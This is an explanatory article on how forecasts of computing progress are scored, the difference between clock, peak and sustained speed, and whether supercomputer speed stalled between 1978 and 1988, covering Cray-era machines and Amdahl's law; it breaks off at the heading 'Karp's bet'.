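# How long-range forecasts of computing progress turned out, and what happened to supercomputer speed between 1978 and 1988

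## What does a forecast of computing progress predict, and when does it count as wrong?

A forecast of computing progress predicts how fast or how cheap computers will be at a later date, or the year when a computer will first manage a given task. Engineers, manufacturers and government agencies have made such forecasts since the 1950s to plan purchases, win funding, and estimate when computers might break a code or match the processing power of a human brain. Many of the dates have now passed, so we can compare the predictions with the machines that followed. To do that, we need to know which quantity the forecaster meant, because "computer speed" can refer to several that grow at different rates. A forecaster who is right about one can be wrong about another by a factor of thousands.

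### The quantities

Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. LineShine, a Chinese machine, is first on the June TOP500 list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Its processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion steps per second (TOP500, 2026).

Peak speed is the most arithmetic that the hardware could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. The usual unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, with the prefixes mega, giga, tera, peta and exa for a million, a billion, a trillion, 10^15 and 10^18. (Older forecasts often use MIPS, million instructions per second, a looser measure of general computer speed.) Manufacturers often cite the peak, which is an upper limit on how fast any program can run. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) criticizes the peak rate, writing that it "gives a computer's speed when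 it is doing nothing". The peak can be calculated without running a program, as the computer scientist Jack Dongarra (1993) did for the Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s, in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*. One clock cycle lasts 6 nanoseconds, and in each cycle a processor can finish one addition and one multiplication. Two operations per 6 nanoseconds make 333 megaflops, and eight processors make 2,667.

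Sustained speed is what a machine reaches on a real program or a benchmark. The best-known benchmark is Linpack, in which the computer solves a large set of linear equations. Solving *n* equations takes about 2*n*³/3 + 2*n*² operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives the speed. The eight-processor Y-MP reached 2,144 megaflops on 1,000 equations, with programmers free to rewrite the software, and 275 megaflops on 100 equations, with no changes to the code. Both results and the peak are correct speeds for the same machine, although the peak is almost ten times the lower result.

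The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives results on a newer test whose demands on data movement are closer to those of many real applications. Japan's Fugaku has less than half the Linpack speed of the American machine Aurora but is nearly three times as fast on HPCG.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or switches, on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Designers can use the extra transistors for more arithmetic units and memory, which may or may not speed up a given program. Extra transistors also don't translate directly into price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, put the growth of circuit density at 60% a year, while the prices of complete systems fell by only about 20% a year because packaging and distribution had fixed costs. At those rates,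 density grows a hundredfold over a decade and prices fall to a tenth.

A forecast can also be about the speed of the machine that a given user can get. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives 2.857 petaflops for the 500th machine on the November 2026 list, about 1/770 of LineShine's speed. The combined speed of all 500 had risen by 4.4% in six months. Meanwhile, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount of AI computing the world adds each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The two growth rates measure different things, since the first is for a total and the second is for new additions, but a university physicist and an engineer at one of those companies face different trends.

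### How far the measures can drift apart

From the Cray Y-MP to LineShine, clock speed rose about ninefold, from 167 megahertz to 1.55 gigahertz, while peak speed rose about a billionfold. The rest of the gain came from doing more work in parallel. The Y-MP had eight processors, each with a peak of two operations per cycle. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, and its peak works out to 128 operations per core per cycle. A 1990 forecast that clock speed would rise tenfold over the next 36 years would have been almost exactly right, but of little use for predicting the speed of supercomputers.

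Whether a forecast came true can also depend on how speed is measured. Suppose someone had predicted in 2020 that the first two-exaflop computer would appear in 2026. The forecast is correct by Linpack speed, because LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops in June 2026 and no machine on the list had passed two before. It is wrong by peak speed, because El Capitan, the earlier machine that LineShine displaced, has a peak of 2.821 exaflops. The dispute over whether supercomputer speed stagnated between 1978 and 1988 depends partly on the same choice of measure.

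### Three ways of making the forecast

Most forecasters of computing measure a past growth rate and assume that it will continue. In 1975 Gordon Bell, then head of research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, predicted that a million-dollar shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997, equivalent to a steady fall of about 20% a year. By his own account the forecast was accurate, although he did not foresee that mass production would cut prices further and put 100 million personal computers a year on the market.

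In 1997 Bell and Gray extrapolated fifty years ahead. They calculated that if processing, storage and networks kept growing at 60% a year, computers in 2047 would be 10 billion times more powerful, and they considered a factor of at least 100,000 safe. The difference comes entirely from the growth rate. Over fifty years, doubling every 18 months gives 10 billion and doubling every three years gives 100,000. Extrapolating a past rate can't predict when that rate will change, and for at least one measure it soon did. The National Research Council found that processors' speed on standard test programs had grown by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

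Some forecasters reason from physical limits. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if every part of a machine has to send a signal to every other part and get an answer back within a one-nanosecond cycle, the machine can be at most 15 centimetres across. But this limits only that design, and engineers can shrink the parts or let a signal take several cycles. So the forecaster has to get the physics right and also show that nobody will find a way around the limit. Sometimes nobody finds a way, or the only way is too expensive. According to the National Research Council, clock speeds stalled mainly because faster clocks need more power, and chips already used so much that a further increase made doubtful economic sense.

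A programme's own target date is a different sort of statement, because the people who announce it also do the work. When an agency or company says that it will have a machine of a certain speed by a certain year, it is making both a prediction and a promise, and often asking for money. Whether the prediction comes true depends on budgets and management as much as on technology. The announcement may also not specify how speed will be measured. InsideHPC's *Should Users Reset Performance Expectations for Exascale?* (2015) quotes Dongarra telling a conference that users of the planned exascale machines would get nowhere near peak speed. Aurora now has a peak of 1.980 exaflops and a Linpack speed of 1.012 exaflops, so it is an exascale machine by either measure. A machine half as fast would have a peak close to one exaflop but a Linpack speed of only about half an exaflop.

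### Turning a growth rate into a date

Many of the boldest forecasts are hardware-based timelines. The forecaster estimates how much computing a task needs, looks up how much is available, and extrapolates to the date when supply meets need:

**arrival date = start date + doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available)**

If the available computing *A* doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it is *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*). Setting this equal to the need *N* and solving for *t* gives the formula for the wait, *T* × log₂(*N*/*A*), where log₂(*N*/*A*) is the number of doublings needed.

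In an invented example, the best machine in 2000 runs at one teraflops and some task needs one petaflops. That thousandfold gap is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so the wait is about 10, 15 or 30 years at doubling times of 12, 18 or 36 months. If the task needs ten times more or ten times less speed than estimated, the date moves by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | Task needs 100 times more | Task needs 1,000 times more | Task needs 10,000 times more |
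|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 18 months | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
| 36 months | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |

When the gap between current and required speed is wide, an error in the growth rate can matter far more than an error in the required speed. If machines must become about a thousand times faster, a forecaster who assumes that speed doubles every 18 months when it really takes 36 will be 15 years out. With the doubling time fixed at 18 months, the estimate of the required speed would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand to produce the same error. A very rough estimate of the required speed can therefore still give a usable date when growth is fast and steady, but a change in the growth rate can ruin a forecast based on a careful estimate. For narrow gaps, the required speed can matter more. If the machine is only four times too slow, a doubling time of 36 months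 instead of 18 moves the date by three years, while a tenfold error in the required speed moves it by about five.

The third input, the computing available today, is easy to get wrong even though it involves no prediction. LineShine's HPCG speed is 22 petaflops, less than 1% of its peak. If the task behaves like HPCG and the forecaster has put the peak into the formula, the forecast date is about seven doublings too early, which is more than ten years at 18 months per doubling. If the people who want to do the task will only ever get something like the 500th machine on the list, the date is too early by another 9.6 doublings, or 14 years.

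Software can make the date earlier or later. Bell and Gray held that algorithms had improved as fast as hardware. Where that is true, the computing power a task needs halves every 18 months while the available power doubles, so a thousandfold gap closes in seven and a half years instead of 15. But the formula gives only the date when the hardware is sufficient, and the task will have to wait longer if nobody knows how to write the program by then.

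### When a forecast has missed

An optimistic miss is a forecast whose date passed before the predicted event happened. A pessimistic miss is a forecast that an event would happen later than it did, or not at all. One person can make both kinds. Bell and Gray wrote that Bell's forecasts of software milestones, such as speech recognition, had tended to be too optimistic, and his hardware forecasts too conservative.

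Some forecasts can be wrong in only one direction. A forecast that computers will be "at least 100,000 times more powerful by 2047" is wrong only if they fall short of that. A forecast that something will never happen can be proved wrong on any day, but it can never be confirmed.

The size of a miss can be given in years or as a factor of speed, and the doubling time converts one into the other. If speeds double every *T* years, a machine that comes *d* years late was short of its forecast by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) on the due date. Three years late is a factor of four when speeds double every 18 months, and a factor of two when they double every 36. The choice of measure affects how bad a miss looks, because a large error in speed can mean a short delay when growth is fast, and a modest one can mean a long delay when growth is slow. If the TOP500 total kept growing at its latest pace, about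 9% a year, a forecast that was too high by a factor of two would need eight years to come true, against a year and a half at Bell and Gray's 60%. Sometimes only one measure is available. When a promised machine is overdue and still does not exist, the shortfall on the due date is known but the delay is not. For a task with no natural scale, such as translating speech, only the years make sense.

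All this requires a forecast that someone can check. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for ways to score old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found that many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. Another from the same year predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

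An example closer to supercomputing is Bell and Gray's prediction, in their chapter, that clusters of loosely connected computers were unlikely to be a useful base for technical computing. That now looks too pessimistic, since Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system of standard processors and graphics chips joined by a network, ranked seventh on the June 2026 list. But one could argue that Eagle's network is far too fast for its computers to count as loosely connected, and the prediction's wording doesn't settle whether they do.

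Precise wording helps only if people keep measuring the same thing. A 1985 forecast of speeds on the 100-equation Linpack would be hard to score against LineShine, because TOP500 ranks machines by a later version of the test, in which the problem can be as large as the machine can hold.

Vague forecasts distort a tally because the person scoring has to drop them or interpret them, and either choice leaves room for bias. Counting only the forecasts people remember distorts it too. Muehlhauser noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. People who believe in it list predictions that look prescient, while people who doubt it list famous failures. A prediction that came true on schedule makes a dull story, so a collection of well-known quotations will probably overstate how often forecasters failed. Bell's summary of his own record probably overstates how often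 he was right, since he chose which forecasts to recall. A fairer count would include every forecast from a source chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes.

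## Did the fastest computers stop getting faster between 1978 and 1988?

No, they kept getting faster. In 1978 the fastest computer that a laboratory could buy was the Cray-1, with a peak of about 160 megaflops. In 1988 it was the Cray Y-MP, with a peak of 2,667 megaflops. Peak speed rose 17-fold in the decade, or 32% a year.

The claim that the fastest computers stopped getting faster between 1978 and 1988 has no clear source, but some evidence supports it. A single processor in Cray's main product line got only about twice as fast in that period, and one well-known data set lists no machine faster than the Cray-1 for at least eight years after 1978.

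### The machines from 1964 to 1991

The usual charts start too late to cover this decade. Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026), for example, plots the record Linpack speed for each year from the TOP500 lists, which begin in 1993. For earlier years we have to piece the record together machine by machine.

Much of that record is the work of Seymour Cray. He built the 6600 and the 7600 at Control Data (CDC), then left in 1972 to found Cray Research, where he designed the Cray-1. It was a vector processor, meaning one instruction could operate on a whole list of numbers. Most of the dates and clock speeds below come from *Supercomputers* (Bell, 2014), and the oldest Linpack results come from *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* (McCallum), a table of computer speeds and prices. Speeds are in megaflops, and a dash marks a missing figure.

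| Machine | Year | Clock (MHz) | Processors | Peak | Linpack, 100 equations | Linpack, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.48 | – |
| CDC 7600 | 1969 | 36 | 1 | 36 | 2 | – |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 80 | 1 | 160 | 12 | – |
| CDC Cyber 205 | 1980 | – | – | 400 | – | – |
| Cray X-MP | 1982 | 105 | 4 | 800 | – | 713 |
| Hitachi S-810 | 1982 | – | – | 800 | – | – |
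| Cray-2 | 1985 | – | 4 | 1,900 | – | 1,410 |
| Cray Y-MP | 1988 | 167 | 8 | 2,667 | 275 | 2,144 |
| Cray C90 | 1991 | – | 16 | 15,200 | – | 14,000 |

After the Cray-1, the table shows no new peak record until 1980, then one every two or three years. The record passed one gigaflops midway through the supposedly flat decade. *In pursuit of the Sun, from Jules Janssen to the present day* (2024), which includes a short history of computers for numerical modelling, credits that milestone to the Cray-2 in 1985.

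Sustained speed also rose. On the 100-equation Linpack benchmark, the Y-MP was 23 times as fast as the Cray-1 if the Cray-1 ran at 12 megaflops, as McCallum reports, or 11 times as fast if it ran at 26, as Bell reports. Bell doesn't name his test, but his figure for the 6600 matches McCallum's Linpack result, so he is probably using the same benchmark, perhaps with later software.

Several other entries are uncertain. Bell dates the four-processor X-MP and the S-810 to 1982, but RedShark News' *Computers are getting faster, but some problems remain the same* gives May 1984 as the date the S-810/20 went online at the University of Tokyo. Moving either machine by two years would change the date of an increase in the record speed but would not remove the increase. The Cray-1's peak is 160 megaflops if it finishes two operations per cycle, though *Fast (past) evolution* gives a range of 160 to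 250 for the one that Europe's weather forecasting centre had in 1977.

Bell's report needs particular care because it gives the Y-MP's peak as 4 gigaflops, 50% more than the clock speed allows. Its table of record machines also lists the C90 under 1988, although the text dates it to 1991. Using the table's date would give a 95-fold rise in peak speed from the Cray-1 to 1988, but the actual rise was 17-fold.

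### One processor or the whole machine

Clock speed, operations per cycle and number of processors contributed differently to the gain in peak speed in two successive 12-year periods.

| | Clock | Operations per cycle, per processor | Processors | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 to Cray-1, 1964–1976 | ×8 | ×6.7 | ×1 | ×53 |
| Cray-1 to Y-MP, 1976–1988 | ×2.1 | ×1 | ×8 | ×17 |

Up to 1976, all of the improvement came from making a single processor faster. The 6600 finished about one floating-point operation every three cycles and the Cray-1 finished two per cycle, while clock speed rose 19% a year. Over the next 12 years, clock speed rose only 6% a year and a Y-MP processor still finished two operations per cycle, so one processor's peak roughly doubled, from 160 to 333 megaflops. A further factor of eight came from putting eight processors in one machine.

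A program that could use only one processor therefore ran twice as fast after 12 years, while one that could divide its work among eight ran up to 17 times as fast. *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer*, a paper about a special-purpose astronomy computer, also attributes most of the growth in supercomputers' peak speed to additional processing units.

That paper puts the growth during the 1980s at about a factor of 100, which looks too high. The gain was only 95-fold over the longer period from the Cray-1 to the C90 in 1991.

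Using the Y-MP as the end point makes progress per processor look worse than it was. The Cray-2, three years older, had a peak of about 475 megaflops per processor, almost three times the Cray-1's. If it finished two operations per cycle like related machines, its clock ran at nearly 240 megahertz. Progress per processor also sped up soon after 1988. The C90 reached 15,200 megaflops with 16 processors of 950 megaflops each. The peak of a single processor had therefore nearly tripled in three years, after only doubling in the previous 12.

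### A possible origin for the flat line

The idea that the fastest computers stopped getting faster may have come from McCallum's table, although this is a guess. McCallum combined results from many benchmarks into one scale, normalized MIPS, on which the VAX-11/780, a common Digital Equipment minicomputer, scores 1. The table lists the Cray-1 under 1978 with a score of 86, and none of its later entries through 1986 matches that. The closest is a two-processor Control Data Cyber from 1985, which scores 60.

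McCallum's rows for 1978 to 1988 leave out the machines that beat the Cray-1, including the X-MP, the Cray-2, the Cyber 205 and the Japanese supercomputers. A plot of the fastest machine to date from this table would therefore jump in 1978 and then stay level for most of a decade.

The starting date also fits, because Los Alamos received its Cray-1 in 1976 and there is no obvious reason to start a stagnation in 1978 unless the data date the machine to that year. McCallum isn't the only one to use the later year. Slashdot's *How a Cray-1 Supercomputer Compares to a Raspberry Pi* quotes Roy Longbottom, who tested computers for the British government, describing the Cray-1 as by far the fastest computer in the world in 1978.

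The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a report on the future of supercomputing, used McCallum's data for its chart of cost and performance. The gaps in the data matter less for McCallum's own subject, the price of computing power, than for a list of speed records.

### A hindcast from 1976

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on a past period, using only the data available beforehand. Suppose that an engineer in 1976 extrapolated peak speed from the 6600 and the Cray-1:

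**growth from 1964 to 1976 = 160 ÷ 3 ≈ 53-fold, or 39% a year**

**forecast for 1988 = 160 × 53 ≈ 8,500 megaflops**

The Y-MP's speed was 2,667 megaflops, less than a third of the forecast. At the old rate of growth, a machine that fast would have arrived in mid-1984, so the Y-MP came about three and a half years late.

Supercomputers had reached the forecast speed by 1991, when the C90 easily exceeded it. The forecast, made 12 years ahead, was therefore too optimistic by at most three years. By 1991, the 1976 trend had reached 23 gigaflops, and the C90 was still a third below that.

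By June 1993 the record was back above the trend line, which had reached 45 gigaflops. The CM-5, which the company Thinking Machines had built from 1,024 microprocessors, had a peak speed of 131 gigaflops and a Linpack speed of 60. The engineer would have looked much too optimistic in 1988 but too cautious in 1993.

The 1976 trend might have held in the 1980s if we had counted announced machines instead of working ones. Control Data's subsidiary ETA announced the ETA10, with eight processors and a speed of 10 gigaflops. Bell grants that the machine operated, but its first customer rejected it because it failed an acceptance test on the Livermore loops, a set of 24 short pieces of scientific code. The test used the harmonic mean, which a single slow loop can drag down. ETA closed in 1989.

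The hindcast's result also depends on where the engineer starts. If the 7600's peak was 36 megaflops, speed grew only 24% a year between the 7600 and the Cray-1. Extending that rate to 1988 gives about 2,100 megaflops, and the Y-MP was almost 30% faster than that.

But the 7600 would reach 36 megaflops only if it finished a floating-point operation in every cycle. Bell credits it with a little over five times the 6600's performance, which suggests a speed closer to 15 megaflops. A starting speed of 15 megaflops again gives a growth rate of 40% a year, and a forecast of over nine gigaflops for 1988. Both starting speeds are defensible, but the forecasts they produce differ by more than a factor of four.

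The Linpack forecast has the same problem, because it depends on which speed is used for the Cray-1. With McCallum's figure of 12 megaflops, speed on 100 equations rose 25-fold between 1964 and 1976. Another 25-fold rise would have brought it to 300 megaflops in 1988, close to the Y-MP's 275. Using Bell's figure of 26 megaflops for the Cray-1 raises the forecast to 1,400, which is far too high.

Growth in peak speed slowed after 1976 if we compare the two 12-year periods, but it's less certain that the slowdown would have surprised a careful forecaster in 1976.

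### The Cray era and the years that followed

Bell calls the decades from 1964 to the early 1990s the Cray era, when the fastest machines had a single memory that served one or more processors. He puts growth in that era at "roughly 40% per year or 100x per decade", but 40% a year compounds to only 29-fold in ten years, and a hundredfold gain would take 58% a year.

His own examples support the lower rate. He describes the Cray T90 of 1995 as about 64,000 times faster than the 6600, which works out to growth of 43% a year over 31 years. From the 6600 to the C90, peak speed grew by 37% a year, or 24-fold per decade.

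In *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing*, Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues also find that peak speeds rose a hundredfold per decade, on average, over 50 years. They call the progress "very steady", which counts against a flat decade but doesn't show that speeds grew equally fast in every decade. Growth at that rate multiplies speed by ten billion in 50 years, and on a chart covering that range, a machine three times too slow sits only slightly below the trend line. If speeds rose only about 24-fold per decade in the Cray era, they must have risen much faster than average in the years before and after it.

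In the years that followed, according to the same article, the total speed on the early TOP500 lists grew by a factor of 1.82 a year, which compounds to about 400-fold in a decade. Dongarra and colleagues split this into a factor of 1.40 a year from faster processors and 1.30 a year from more processors per machine. Between the Cray-1 and the Y-MP, the factors were 1.06 for processor speed and 1.19 for the number of processors. Both were lower in the earlier period, but the growth in processor speed differed more.

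The milestone dates show the same acceleration. *In pursuit of the Sun* dates the first megaflops machine to 1961. The first gigaflops machine came 24 years later. The next thousandfold increase took 12 years, if we accept Bell's date of 1997 for the first teraflops machine, ASCI Red. *Scientific Computing*, which compares 1988 with 1998, lists vector supercomputers of up to 2,000 megaflops in 1988 and highly parallel machines of up to 1,000 gigaflops in 1998. That is a 500-fold gain, compared with 17-fold in the previous ten years.

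By these standards, the fastest machines improved slowly between 1978 and 1988. Their speed also grew more slowly than the long-run average for computer power in general, which *The Progress of Computing* puts at close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002.

### Prices and microprocessors

The Cray-1 cost about $8 million and an eight-processor Y-MP about $20 million, so a megaflops of peak speed cost $50,000 on the first and $7,500 on the second. Before adjusting for inflation, peak speed per dollar rose nearly sevenfold in 12 years, or 17% a year. The rest of the 17-fold gain in speed came from buyers spending more on each machine.

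Supercomputers also became far more common. Time's 1988 article *Fast and Smart* counted about 300 of them, at $5 million to $25 million each, and reported that sales had grown by 25% a year or more over the past decade. If computing per dollar rose 17% a year, the supercomputing capacity sold annually grew about 46% a year, or 45-fold in the decade. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the supply of supercomputing grew much faster than the record speed.

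Smaller computers got cheaper as well. In McCallum's table, the price of a VAX-11/780 falls from $500,000 in 1979 to $145,000 in 1985 for the same speed, a drop of 19% a year, which is close to the rate Bell used for his 1975 forecast. The price of a MIPS fell faster on personal computers, from about $31,000 on the Osborne-1, a 1981 portable whose speed McCallum had to estimate, to $5,000 on the Apple Macintosh three years later.

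On the same scale the Cray-1 cost $93,000 per MIPS, so a Macintosh buyer got 19 times as much computing per dollar for general-purpose work. On Linpack, which measures speed at solving equations, the Macintosh's score rounds to zero. A 1985 IBM PC/AT with an added arithmetic chip managed about 0.01 megaflops for $4,950, or roughly $500,000 per megaflops. The Cray-1, seven years older by McCallum's dating, cost $670,000 per megaflops. Since the PC's score has only one significant digit, the two machines were about equally good value for solving equations. The National Research Council similarly found that sustained computing cost roughly as much on the Cray-1 as on an Apple II, an earlier personal computer.

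During the 1980s microprocessors closed much of that gap. According to the GRAPE-4 paper, they became about 1,000 times faster, mainly because they came to need far fewer cycles for each floating-point operation. Bell writes that at the end of the decade the start-up Ardent was selling a four-processor "personal supercomputer" that ran at over 100 megaflops, roughly the speed of a Cray-1.

By 1989 people were arguing over whether microprocessors had overtaken supercomputers. In the online discussion *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, McCalpin (1989) quoted Eugene Brooks of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who held that the best microprocessors were now faster than supercomputers on scalar code, which handles numbers one at a time. In a later exchange with Brooks, *The Killer Micro From Hell*, McCalpin (1989) estimated that a four-processor Cray Y-MP was about 290 times as fast as a computer with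 an R3000, a leading microprocessor of the time. Both could be right if they had different programs in mind, because a Cray was fastest on long lists of numbers and lost most of its advantage on code it couldn't process that way.

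## Why was progress per processor so slow in that decade, and what ended it?

Supercomputer users noticed the slowdown at the time. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 25* reports that George Michael of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory said on a mid-1980s television programme that the fastest computers had improved a hundredfold in the 1950s and again in the 1960s, but less than tenfold in the 1970s. Peak speeds roughly support him, since the Cray-1 was four to eleven times as fast as the CDC 7600. Michael blamed components that could go no faster, design mistakes, and machines that performed well only on strangely written programs. Officials in Washington blamed a market too small to pay for better parts.

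### Heat and wires

Cray built the Cray-1 from emitter-coupled logic (ECL), a family of bipolar transistor circuits that switch quickly but use a lot of power. A fast machine has to be compact to keep its wires short, which makes it hard to cool. Bell describes Freon running through cooling plates in the 6600 and a liquid called Fluorinert flowing through the circuit modules in the Cray-2.

Between the early 1950s and the Cray-1, cycle times fell from 12 microseconds to 12 nanoseconds, a thousandfold gain. In *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983), a group of US officials writing for the Federal Coordinating Council on Science, Engineering and Technology (FCCSET) expected at most another factor of ten from faster components. Worlton had already ruled out a hundredfold gain from components in the 1980s in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (1981),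 a lecture to users and makers of fast computers.

Both forecasts proved correct for Cray's machines. Even the T90 of 1995, the last of the line, ran at 450 megahertz, less than six times the clock speed of the Cray-1.

This was a practical limit on one kind of circuit, and fundamental physical limits were still far off. Worlton, who worked at Los Alamos, listed several problems with very small circuits, such as heating up more when they switch and changing state spontaneously. But he also reported a general belief that computers would not reach fundamental limits before 2000, and he thought silicon features could shrink to a tenth of their width by then.

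### Memory and long lists

Heat may explain the slow rise in clock speed, but it doesn't explain why a Cray processor still finished only two operations per cycle in 1988. More was possible, since the T90's peak of 64 gigaflops across 32 processors works out to about four operations per cycle each.

Memory speed was part of the reason. To add two lists of numbers, a processor reads two numbers and writes one for every addition, so 80 million additions a second, or one per cycle on the Cray-1, require moving 240 million words a second to and from memory. By Bell's figures, the Cray-1's memory could supply 320 million words a second, from 16 banks that each delivered a word every 50 nanoseconds. Two operations per cycle would have needed 480 million, so the Cray-1 could reach that peak rate only by reusing numbers already in its vector registers, a small store inside the processor. Designers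 could add more banks, but at a cost, and the Y-MP's single memory had to supply eight processors.

Control Data's Cyber 205 processor did more arithmetic at once, but Worlton's preliminary timings indicate how hard it was to keep it running at full speed. Each of its four pipelines produced a result every 20 nanoseconds, for a total of 200 million results a second, or 400 million operations if each result combined two. Starting on a new list of numbers took about a microsecond. Calculating with a list of 100 numbers then took half a microsecond, so the processor ran at about a third of full speed on lists of that length.

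The Cyber 205 took 225 nanoseconds for each number it had to handle one at a time. If a tenth of the results came that way and the rest came from lists of 1,000, it averaged 36 million results a second. Doubling the pipelines to eight would have raised that only to 39 million, so extra arithmetic units were mostly a waste of money for such a program.

### A market of 70 machines

By the time of the FCCSET report, Cray Research and Control Data, the only makers of supercomputers in the Cray-1's class, had sold about 70 of them. The US government had bought or leased more than half. Chipmakers had little reason to develop special fast circuits for so few customers when they could sell to makers of personal and business computers. American supercomputer companies already had to get some of their memory chips from Japan. According to an appendix to the report, a key reason American supercomputers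 "have evolved so slowly in the last decade" was that their makers did not produce their own chips.

Worlton also mentioned a feeling at the weapons laboratories, which bought supercomputers, that manufacturers were content with a fourfold improvement per generation because it suited their marketing. The laboratories wanted a tenfold improvement.

Japan offers a rough test of the argument about chips, because Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu were among the world's eight largest semiconductor makers and could design chips for their own supercomputers. In 1993 a four-processor NEC SX-3 had a peak speed of 26 gigaflops, or 6.5 per processor, nearly seven times the peak of a processor in Cray's C90. The gap on real programs may have been much smaller, but the comparison suggests that a company with its own chip factories could build much faster individual processors than Cray Research did.

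### New circuits and national projects

Several organizations tried to replace ECL with something faster. One candidate was the Josephson junction, a switch made of two superconducting layers with a thin barrier between them. Worlton expected that by about 1990 it would give a computer about ten times as fast as existing supercomputers, without any change in design. The junction works only near absolute zero, at around −270°C. In the television programme, Hideo Aiso, a professor at Keio University, warned that the junctions would break down if they warmed to room temperature, and doubted that anyone could build a large computer from them. IBM, which had the best-known project, gave it up in 1983.

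Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that can switch faster than silicon, got further. In 1989 Cray Research could not afford two major projects at once, so Seymour Cray left to finish the Cray-3 at a new company, Cray Computer. The machine used gallium arsenide and ran at 500 megahertz (a 2-nanosecond cycle), three times the Y-MP's clock speed. The company also built a Cray-4 with twice the clock speed of the Cray-3. The circuits worked, but the National Research Council includes Cray Computer in a long list of failed supercomputer ventures. Another company, Tera, started in 1987, also chose gallium arsenide, and delivered an eight-processor machine in 1998.

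The engineers of the ETA10 instead cooled ordinary silicon chips with liquid nitrogen, which doubled the clock speed. The chips were CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which needed much less power than ECL and would soon become the dominant technology. But the machine's design was based on Control Data's STAR, an early vector computer that was slow at handling numbers one at a time, which helps explain why the ETA10 failed its acceptance test. Control Data had lost $567 million in 1985 and could not keep ETA going.

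In the early 1980s, Japan's government backed two national projects. One of them, SuperSpeed, involved six companies and received about $100 million from the trade ministry. It aimed to reach 10 gigaflops by 1989, which FCCSET estimated was about 100 times the speed of the Cray-1. Its researchers worked on Josephson junctions, gallium arsenide, and parallel designs. Commercial vector machines reached the target speed roughly on schedule. The C90 exceeded it in 1991, and NEC's SX-3 had done so by 1993.

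The Fifth Generation project was a ten-year attempt to build computers for artificial intelligence, with about $430 million for its first five years. It aimed at logical reasoning, so its success can't be measured in FLOPS. The National Research Council concluded that the project ultimately posed little threat to American computer companies. But the project alarmed the US government, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. According to Bell, the initiative missed its goals in artificial intelligence, and DARPA redirected it to supercomputing in 1990.

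### Amdahl's law

The alternative to making processors faster was to use more of them. FCCSET called for machines 200 times as capable as existing ones by 1990, and considered parallel processing the only feasible way to reach that goal soon. Many specialists doubted that software could make use of so many processors. Their main argument was one the computer designer Gene Amdahl had presented in 1967.

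Suppose that a program takes one hour on a single processor, and that a share *s* of the work has to run in sequence. With *N* processors, the sequential part still takes *s* hours, while the rest takes (1 − *s*)/*N*. So:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)**

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. If 1% of the work is sequential, the program can never run more than 100 times faster, even with a million processors.

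| Sequential share | 8 processors | 100 processors | 1,024 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 91 | 506 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 4% | 6.3 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |

If 1% of a program's work must run sequentially, an eight-processor machine like the Y-MP loses very little speed, while a machine with 1,024 processors reaches less than a tenth of its potential speed.

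The same arithmetic applies to a vector processor, where *s* is the share of work it can't do on whole lists. Michael said Livermore's programmers had found it easy to convert about 60% of a program for the STAR. With the other 40% unconverted, even an infinitely fast vector unit would make the program only 2.5 times faster.

Worlton used the law to compare two designs with the same combined speed, eight times that of a Cray-1. One has 16 processors, each half as fast as a Cray-1, and the other has four, each twice as fast as a Cray-1. The first design is slower than a Cray-1 unless more than half of the work runs in parallel, while the second is at least twice as fast as a Cray-1 even when none of it does. He concluded that a small number of fast processors was the less risky choice, and Cray Research sold machines of that kind throughout the 1980s.

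How much this mattered depended on how much of a real program had to run sequentially, which nobody knew. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had conjectured that the speed-up would grow only as the base-2 logarithm of the number of processors, so 1,024 processors would be only ten times faster than one. Worlton thought this too pessimistic. He cited David Kuck, who had estimated in 1972 that ordinary Fortran programs could run more than ten times faster on 32 processors. Worlton also calculated a middle case, in which a program does equal shares of its work on one processor, two processors, three, and so on up to the full number. On 1,024 processors, that gives a speed-up of 136. According to the National Research Council, the conventional view in the early 1980s was that Amdahl's law would limit many important programs to speed-ups in the tens or low hundreds.

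### Karp's bet

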